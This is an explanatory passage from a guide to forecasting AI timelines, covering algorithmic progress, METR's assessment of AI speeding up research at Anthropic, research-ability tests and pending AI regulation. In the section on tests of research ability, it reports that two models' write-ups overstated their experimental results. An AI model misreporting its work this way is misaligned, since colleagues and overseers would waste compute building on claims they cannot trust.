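where $F$ is training compute. An algorithm that raises $b$ is equally useful to everyone. One that raises $k$ makes each increase in compute worth more, so it helps the biggest training runs most. If $k$ rises by 20%, an algorithm that breaks even at some level of compute saves a factor of 10 at 100,000 times that level and a factor of 100 at ten billion times.

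Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence of this in the history of language models. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from small models to measure how much each contributed. At that scale, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test.

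They then trained models of several sizes with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, reaching an estimated 352-fold at the scale of 2023 models. A better balance between model size and data, which also helps more in large runs, contributed another 3.7-fold gain. Together these two changes made up 88% of the explained gain, measured in logarithms.

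Whether progress appears to continue can depend on what researchers compare a new model with. For example, a series of ever larger models might all use the same improved Transformer, with no new inventions between the first and the last. Their efficiency seems to rise 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over them grows with compute, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

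This casts doubt on the assumption of steady algorithmic progress, but the experiments used at most $10^{18}$ operations, and the researchers extrapolated to 2023 models that used over ten thousand times as many. Epoch AI also notes that AI kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found a similar split, with scale accounting for most of the gains at the frontier and better methods mainly allowing much smaller models to perform nearly as well.

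It seems sensible for a forecast to assume that algorithmic progress depends partly on compute. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. A threefold yearly gain would then become 1.7-fold, in addition to the lost growth in compute itself.

### Do current methods lack something essential?

Some researchers think that no amount of compute or data will get current methods to human-level AI. A March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) received answers from 475 researchers, about two thirds of them academics and 19% from companies. The Decoder reported that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also listed long-term planning, continuous learning and a basic understanding of the real world among the things that AI still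 struggled with.

AI has since achieved results that many of those researchers probably didn't expect. In July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the revised tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The same month, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Another AI had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao thought brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

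These results make it hard to argue that current systems can't find original ideas or carry out a long plan, but they don't show that the 76% were wrong about AGI. "Current approaches" is vague, and someone could argue that thousands of cooperating agents trained with reinforcement learning are more than a scaled-up version of early-2025 systems. Answers in mathematics are also easier to check than in almost any other field, and a system could prove theorems without being able to learn an unfamiliar job.

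The doubters' best argument now concerns how AI learns. People pick up a new job in months from a modest amount of messy experience. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that AI has become much better at learning from few examples, and thinks that companies have mostly given it wider and better data. AI understands the Transformer well partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. Forethought points out that a technique invented next year will start with none of these. Many jobs also leave few records and have no automatic way to check the work, so it isn't obvious that more text or more reinforcement learning would help. The results of Gundlach and colleagues give the doubters some historical support, because most of the progress they could explain came from two rare changes.

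Daniel Kokotajlo made the best case for the other side in AI Futures Project's December 2025 update. He argued that deep learning has overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years. He found it plausible that AI is still limited in learning after deployment and learning from little data, but wasn't sure that it needs either ability to automate AI research. A company could pool the experience of all its deployed agents, update the model regularly and give it huge files of notes. If this is enough to automate the research, AI can then help find whatever is still missing. Forethought adds that a better way of learning would probably carry over to other fields, as the Transformer, designed for text, did to images and sound.

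*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes this as one of the main disagreements in the field, and notes that people in the same organisation disagree on such questions even when they look at the same data. Much of the answer depends on the milestone. For an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's argument looks stronger, because the company can see exactly where the AI fails at its own work and build training tasks to fix it. The doubters' argument is stronger for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would have to master fields where such training is much harder to arrange.

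### Put the missing breakthrough into the forecast

A forecaster can include this doubt without settling the argument. It takes two numbers: the probability $q$ that the milestone requires a breakthrough nobody has made yet, and the rate $\lambda$ at which such breakthroughs arrive. Kokotajlo has considered something similar, giving new paradigms a fixed chance each year of changing the trend. If the chance is the same at every moment, the probability that the milestone is still waiting for the breakthrough after $t$ years is

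$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

If there is a 40% chance that the milestone needs a breakthrough, and such breakthroughs arrive at an average rate of one every five years, the probability that a needed breakthrough is still missing after four years is 0.4 × $e^{-0.8}$, or 18%.

To get a date, combine this with an ordinary forecast that assumes no breakthrough is necessary. Let $F(t)$ be that forecast's probability that the milestone has arrived by year $t$. If the breakthrough and the other progress are independent, and the milestone arrives once both are in place, the combined probability is

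$$F(t)\left(1 - q\,e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

The table applies this to an invented forecast with a median of three years and a 90th percentile of five. (The forecast is lognormal, so its late tail is longer than its early one.)

| Chance of needing a breakthrough | Average wait for one | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 40% | 5 years | 3.4 years | 7.5 years |
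| 40% | 20 years | 3.9 years | 28 years |
| 80% | 5 years | 4.1 years | 10 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 9.4 years | 42 years |

In the second row, the median moves by five months and the 90th percentile by two and a half years. The median moves less because there is a 60% chance that the breakthrough isn't necessary, and those cases alone can bring the total probability to 50%. Even if the breakthrough never came, the median would be only 4.4 years. The total reaches 90% only after the breakthrough has arrived in most of the cases that require it.

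This protection disappears when $q$ is above 50%. A long wait for the breakthrough then moves the median a long way, as the last row shows. However, a forecaster shouldn't set $q$ to 76% just because 76% of the AAAI respondents thought success unlikely. That figure is the share of respondents who held this view, not the probability that they were right.

The arrival rate is even harder to estimate. Gundlach and colleagues identified two big changes between 2012 and 2023, or about one every five or six years. But both reduced the compute needed for existing abilities, and the next breakthrough may have to supply an ability that AI lacks. When the rate is this uncertain, it is better to average the forecasts from several rates than to use one rate in the middle. If rates of one breakthrough in five years and one in twenty years are equally likely, the chance of still waiting after ten years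 is 15%. Using the average of the two rates gives only 11%, because it understates how long the wait would last in the slow case.

The model leaves out the time needed to turn a discovery into a working product, which would push the forecast date later. It can also count the same uncertainty twice. A forecast that already gives 10% to dates after 2070, as Lifland's did in August, presumably includes some cases where the problem needs a new idea. The forecaster should remove those cases before accounting for the need for a breakthrough separately.

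The rate may also change, especially if AI starts to invent training methods itself. If AI doubled the speed of this research from the start, the chance of still waiting after four years would fall from 18% to 8%.

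## Estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research

After eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's help with the research was probably a large part of the reason. A forecaster has to decide how much to trust this conclusion, and whether the pace will hold steady, slow or keep rising in 2027.

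### What makes the loop speed up

Better AI does more research, and more research produces better AI. Whether each round goes faster than the last depends on how much an improvement in AI raises research output, and on how much harder the next improvement is to find. In a simple model,

$$\frac{S'}{S} \propto X\,\frac{S^{\gamma}}{S^{\beta}}$$

$S$ is again the efficiency of AI software, and $X$ is the research output that people and compute would produce without AI's help. Each doubling of $S$ multiplies research output by $2^{\gamma}$, but the next doubling needs $2^{\beta}$ times as much output as the last one.

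Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, so each doubling takes 41% more research output than the one before, and the company adds no people or compute. If AI's help raises output by 19% ($\gamma = 0.25$), each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. If it raises output by 68% ($\gamma = 0.75$), each doubling takes 16% less time than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if $\gamma$ is greater than $\beta$.

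Companies do add people and compute, of course. If $X$ grows at a steady rate and $\gamma$ is below $\beta$, software progress eventually settles at a steady pace, which is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma/\beta}$$

times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. When $\gamma$ is half of $\beta$, that is twice as fast. So AI can double the speed of software progress permanently without setting off an explosion, and a measured doubling doesn't tell us which side of the line we are on. (In reality $\gamma$ probably rises as AI takes over more of the research, so a loop can start below the line and cross it later.)

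### Why staff must speed up more than progress does

People often confuse how fast researchers work with how fast AI progresses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a speedup in researchers' work as "serial labor acceleration". A fourfold acceleration means that AI is as useful to a company as having its technical staff do everything, from coding to meetings, four times as fast without AI. This helps much more than quadrupling the staff, because a bigger team has to divide up the work and coordinate.

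Even so, making staff four times as fast speeds up AI progress by much less than four times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster staff would have to work to double overall progress. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) Part of AI progress comes from bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, so software progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of the labour speedup, so tripling software progress requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra's range for the required labour speedup is four to nine times.

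Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar equation by Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{experimental compute}^{0.45}$$

The table applies it with experimental compute unchanged, assuming that software normally supplies two thirds of AI progress.

| Speed of staff | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
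|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 7x | 2.9x | 2.3x |
| 12x | 3.9x | 2.9x |

These speeds apply when the help first arrives. They fall afterwards because a company that moves faster uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose making staff six times as fast was enough to double the pace of progress at first, and software is now one doubling ahead of its old trend. If that doubling made further progress take 25% more research output, staff would have to be about nine times as fast (6 × 1.25²) to keep the doubled pace. This is why Cotra thinks the speedup at Anthropic might have to be about tenfold by now, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

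### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI use, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

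The data covered newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, which make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when the Mythos model appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could support that reading. METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

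METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI under other assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
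| METR's overall judgement | about 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gain, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, and their tasks are well specified, so they provide little evidence about messier work.

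METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team agreed with it, but not everyone.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

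Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check the analysis behind that finding. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety.

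METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The 80% therefore deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but it is still the judgement of a few people, and METR says the evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

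Anthropic's figures were similar. In August it had reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

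### How AI Futures Project got to 2027

Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's findings to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In rough terms, total progress is 1.9 times as fast, and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, which is 0.72. They estimate that this is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. In response, they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in those simulations was February 2027.

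That is extremely early because, in most of the matching simulations, AI already has good research taste (in the median case, as good as a typical researcher's) and keeps speeding up its own improvement. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because most simulations that reach 1.7 take less than six months to get there from 1.2.

The group also tried simpler methods.

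| What continues | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Recent growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Recent rise in the automation of tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The group based its November forecast on these dates and METR's report. It predicted that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

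Discarding simulations that don't fit is a standard way to update a model, but a strict version treats the new measurement as exact. Here it is anything but exact. Suppose 4% of simulations are "fast" and the other 96% are "slow". METR would report something like its actual findings 80% of the time in a fast world and, because benchmarks are noisy and judgements fallible, 10% of the time in a slow one. The probability of the fast world is then

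$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.8}{0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = 25\%$$

A strict filter would make it 100%. The 10% is invented, and a forecaster who trusts METR more should use a lower number; 1% gives an answer of 77%. A model that gave such a low probability to what happened may have the wrong structure, so the few surviving simulations could be right about November for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for such faults but reached no strong conclusions, and they sensibly didn't adopt February as their overall forecast. Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, put SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

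### Is it AI, or more compute for experiments?

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but later changed his mind. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. Using Greenblatt's equation, Tadepalli calculates that doubling compute for experiments relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

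He also thinks Anthropic very probably did increase its experimental compute. When researchers get faster, each unit of experimental compute becomes more valuable, so a sensible company buys more or moves some from other uses. If compute rises in proportion to the labour speedup, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in software progress (measured in logarithms) and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

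It may be fair to credit AI with the past year's extra compute, since the company wouldn't have moved it to experiments without AI, but that doesn't help much in forecasting the next year. A company can shift compute to experiments only until it runs short for everything else. After that, experimental compute can grow no faster than the company's total supply, a limit that doesn't apply to AI's direct contribution.

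The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), which is that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's progress on the public capabilities index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credits AI assistance for that speedup, because the coding agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

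This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, and it doesn't depend on secret evidence. It can also be tested against Anthropic's future pace, which should stay at about twice the old rate if reasoning training caused the change. If AI is causing the change, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, unless ideas get harder to find just as quickly.

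Here is how much of a speedup remains for AI under different combinations.

| Total acceleration | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (all developers included) | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 1.9x (main analysis) | 1.45x | 1.7x |

AI Futures Project used the highest figure in the table. A central estimate near 1.5 seems better. That is still a big effect, and it is above the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

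### What staff say about their own speed

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra noticed that the average was surprisingly close to the tenfold speedup her calculation required.

Tadepalli doesn't believe the reported speedup. Even a sevenfold speedup would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its best AI. He doubts that the company's researchers would agree to either trade. He suggests that people remember the occasions when AI helped most, and that asking for a multiple leads them to give bigger answers. Someone who says "12 times" might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive", which means the same thing.

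The OpenAI survey that he cites asked about such trades directly. As an alternative to losing 40% of the team's headcount, the median researcher would give up 30% of its compute to avoid going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli's figures imply that a team's output rises with about the square root of headcount, in units of individual speed, so keeping 60% of the team is like slowing everyone down by a factor of $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 0.77. Making up for that takes a speedup of 1.3. The answer about compute also gives about 1.3:

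$$\left(0.7^{-0.45}\right)^{1/0.55} \approx 1.3$$

Two quite different questions give the same answer, which is reassuring. But that answer measures the speedup over GPT-5.2 rather than over having no AI, so the full speedup must be larger. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total would be about 2. The respondents also work at OpenAI, where AI may help less. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be above 1.3, but not by that much.

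Estimates from code fall in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI, but that this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if each line was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as fast, though others at METR disagreed.

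The polls are the weakest of these sources. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. A staff speedup of 2 to 5 times seems more believable than 12 times. In the table above, that range corresponds to overall progress 1.3 to about 2 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, which is consistent with much of what METR found.

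### Could the loop still be too weak?

In September, before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam wrote the most detailed sceptical case, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simple model above, this would put $\gamma/\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would eventually make software progress only 11–25% faster.

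Smith (2026) summarizes Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in its ability adds less speed than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's report has badly weakened that point, at least for Anthropic, but the other three don't depend on it. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, and still find that each unit of it costs more than the last.

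The estimates differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. If AI has made overall progress 1.2 times as fast, software progress is about 1.3 times as fast, and the simple model gives a $\gamma/\beta$ of 0.23, close to Naam's. If overall progress is 1.7 times as fast, $\gamma/\beta$ is about 0.5, which is still below 1. But these values assume that the pace has settled, and it may well still be rising. A feedback loop that was going to run away would also pass through 1.2 and 1.7 first, and Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

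Cindy Wu, a critic of Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030, said that most of the work in AI research is turning vague aims into measures that an AI can't game. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that improvements found with such measures tend to carry over to other tasks. This is a good reason to expect AI to get better at much of AI research, but it doesn't show that each improvement will speed up the next one enough to support his forecast.

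The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to inferring faster progress from automated tasks. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. If people must still do a tenth of the work, and can't do it any faster, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast. A tenfold speedup would still be enormous, so his argument counts more against a runaway feedback loop than against the acceleration that METR measured.

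Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's return to the front with its Gemini 4 models as evidence that better internal AI is not decisive. If it were, a company that had fallen behind should have found it hard to catch up. The argument is reasonable but weak, because outsiders can compare only the models that companies release. His point that METR studied only AI research is relevant to the dates for TED-AI, but not to those for SAR.

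### Tests of research ability

Controlled tests don't rely on company secrets or staff opinions to show what AI can do. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. This would be a serious problem in a real research programme because colleagues would waste compute building on those results.

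Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't measure how well they can invent one. New models are eventually exposed to every published discovery, so a test of originality is useful for only a short time.

*TasteVal*, published the same month, is much more favourable to AI. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so the test separates research taste from coding skill. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, AI would have matched the best experts less than four months earlier.

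If AI chose every experiment at a company and did as well as in the test, the effect would be the same as having 2.3 times as much compute. In Greenblatt's equation, that would make software progress 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45, times as fast. Limits on compute would still slow the loop, but by less than in calculations that count only AI's help with coding.

The two studies may both be right, because choosing the next experiment in a task that someone else has set up is easier than inventing a new method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who originally worked on those questions rejected both results. That study dates from July, and at the rate of improvement measured in *TasteVal*, AI's taste would have improved by more than half by October. For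 now, AI seems able to carry out and steer a good deal of research, but seems much weaker at coming up with the rare ideas that open a new direction. Small improvements can add up to a large speedup, so an Automated Coder or even a SAR might not need those ideas often.

### The measurement that would settle most

Growth in experimental compute is probably the most useful number that outsiders lack. Suppose overall progress is 1.9 times as fast as normal, and software normally supplies two thirds of it. Software progress must then be about 2.35 times as fast as normal. The staff speedup needed to explain this depends heavily on how much compute the researchers had for experiments.

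| Experimental compute compared with its trend | Staff speedup required |
|---|---|
| On trend | 4.7x |
| Twice the trend | 2.7x |
| Four times the trend | 1.5x |

Cotra's view roughly matches the first row, before she allows for ideas getting harder to find, and the OpenAI survey fits the last. Companies already know this number and could give it to an auditor every quarter, along with their headcount and an estimate of how much training compute their new methods save. The auditor could publish only the ratios.

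A trial would be better still, because it could separate AI's help from everything else that changed in the same year. A company could randomly assign research teams to use either its newest AI or a model from a year earlier, give every team the same experimental compute for two months, and measure how much training compute each team's discoveries save. METR's eight-hour uplift study used a similar design, but eight hours is too short for the choice of research direction to matter much. Giving some teams older AI would slow some of the company's research, which is presumably why nobody has published such a trial.

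Repeating the trial every six months would also show whether the loop is getting stronger. A rise in the staff speedup from 3 to 3.5 would suggest a faster but fairly steady pace, while a rise from 3 to 9 would be strong evidence for the AI Futures Project's dates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, so the first trial would be most useful if it started soon.

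## Estimate the effect of regulation and geopolitics

Compute and algorithms usually improve along fairly smooth curves, but a government can go from ignoring a technology to restricting it very quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident. Days later, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Democrat and a Republican in the House unveiled a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous.

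Regulation and geopolitics depend on people's choices, which forecasts can influence. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) disclose that they advised a co-sponsor of a California bill that would slow AI research.

### Combine the conditional forecasts

A forecaster can answer the technical and political questions separately and combine the answers at the end. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if nobody intervenes and a 20% chance under a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown. The overall chance is

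$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 48\%$$

The two conditional chances are 40 points apart, so each ten-point increase in the chance of a slowdown lowers the total by four points. A forecaster who can only place the chance of a slowdown between 10% and 50% can still place the total between 40% and 56%.

The calculation gives too high a probability if fast progress makes a slowdown more likely. It probably does, because politicians are more likely to act when new AI abilities alarm them. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, with a slowdown in 30 of them. In 60 of the 100, AI would reach the milestone in time if nobody intervened, and a slowdown would prevent this two times out of three. If slowdowns are equally common in fast and slow futures, they happen in 18 of the 60 fast ones. The milestone still arrives in 6 of those 18 and in the other 42, for a total of 48. If slowdowns instead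 happen in 27 of the 60 fast futures and only 3 of the 40 slow ones, the overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%, but the milestone arrives in only 9 + 33 = 42 futures.

The formula still works, but the input should be 47% rather than 60%, because 33 of the 70 futures without a slowdown reach the milestone. Forecasts that assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, such as the August ones by Lifland and colleagues, correspond to the 60%, so putting them directly into the formula gives a total that is somewhat too high.

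### Limits on release and limits on development

The Automated Coder (AC) milestone is reached on the day such a system first exists, even if only one company's staff can use it. A law that delayed the system's release would hardly change that date, although lower sales might eventually leave less money for compute. Legal limits on research inside the company could change the date a lot.

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The present rules are hard to forecast,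 because in August senators were still asking the administration, in a letter, what standards it uses to restrict models (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The Foundation for American Innovation described an earlier version that would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

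The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally, not just before release. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

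Most of the draft's measures would start too late if AI progresses fastest, which is when they would matter most. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill is signed. Even if the president signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, ten months after the median date for AC that Daniel Kokotajlo gave in August. Hashim and colleagues give no odds for any of the bills. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump could veto the act.

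A mandatory test before release may cause almost no delay. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for a mandatory CAISI evaluation that couldn't block a model's release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

A California bill called SB 27, introduced in early December, takes nearly the opposite approach to a release licence. From April 2027 it would limit the share of compute that the biggest developers could use for AI research. It would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations. For some time after finishing a model, they could sell it to customers but couldn't use it to automate their own research. Mowshowitz (2026)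 adds in *RTFB* that the bill could lead to speed limits and even absolute limits on capability.

None of these bills is law. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, is already in effect but voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each should form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

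| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Neither release nor development |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Release |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Mainly release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal proposal from July | Use of models that already exist |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Release, internal use and the pace of development |
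| California's SB 27 | State bill | Research compute and the use of new models for research |

The accord alone shouldn't change a forecast for AC. But it could make a later limit quicker to introduce, because auditors who already know a company could check how it uses its compute.

An AI company's support for slowing down in general is weak evidence that it will accept a particular limit. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps. But a month earlier, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) had criticized a leaked draft bill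 from the company for arguably making it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

### How long a limit would delay progress

If a limit lasts for $H$ months and makes progress $N$ times slower, companies make only $H/N$ months of normal progress in that time. So

$$\text{delay} = H\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

A complete halt for a year delays AI progress by 12 months. Slowing progress to a sixth of its normal pace for a year delays it by 10 months, and slowing it to half delays it by 6. Once a limit is fairly strict, extending it adds much more delay than tightening it.

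AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects competition with China to determine how long a US-only limit could last. It estimates the US lead at 4 to 8 months. Much of China's progress comes from American methods and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies stopped, China would have less to copy and would take about a year to catch up. The US could therefore gain "at most a year or so" by acting alone, but years or even decades through an international agreement. The group wants a slowdown, so it has little reason to underestimate how much time one could gain. It doesn't estimate how likely the government is to adopt its proposals.

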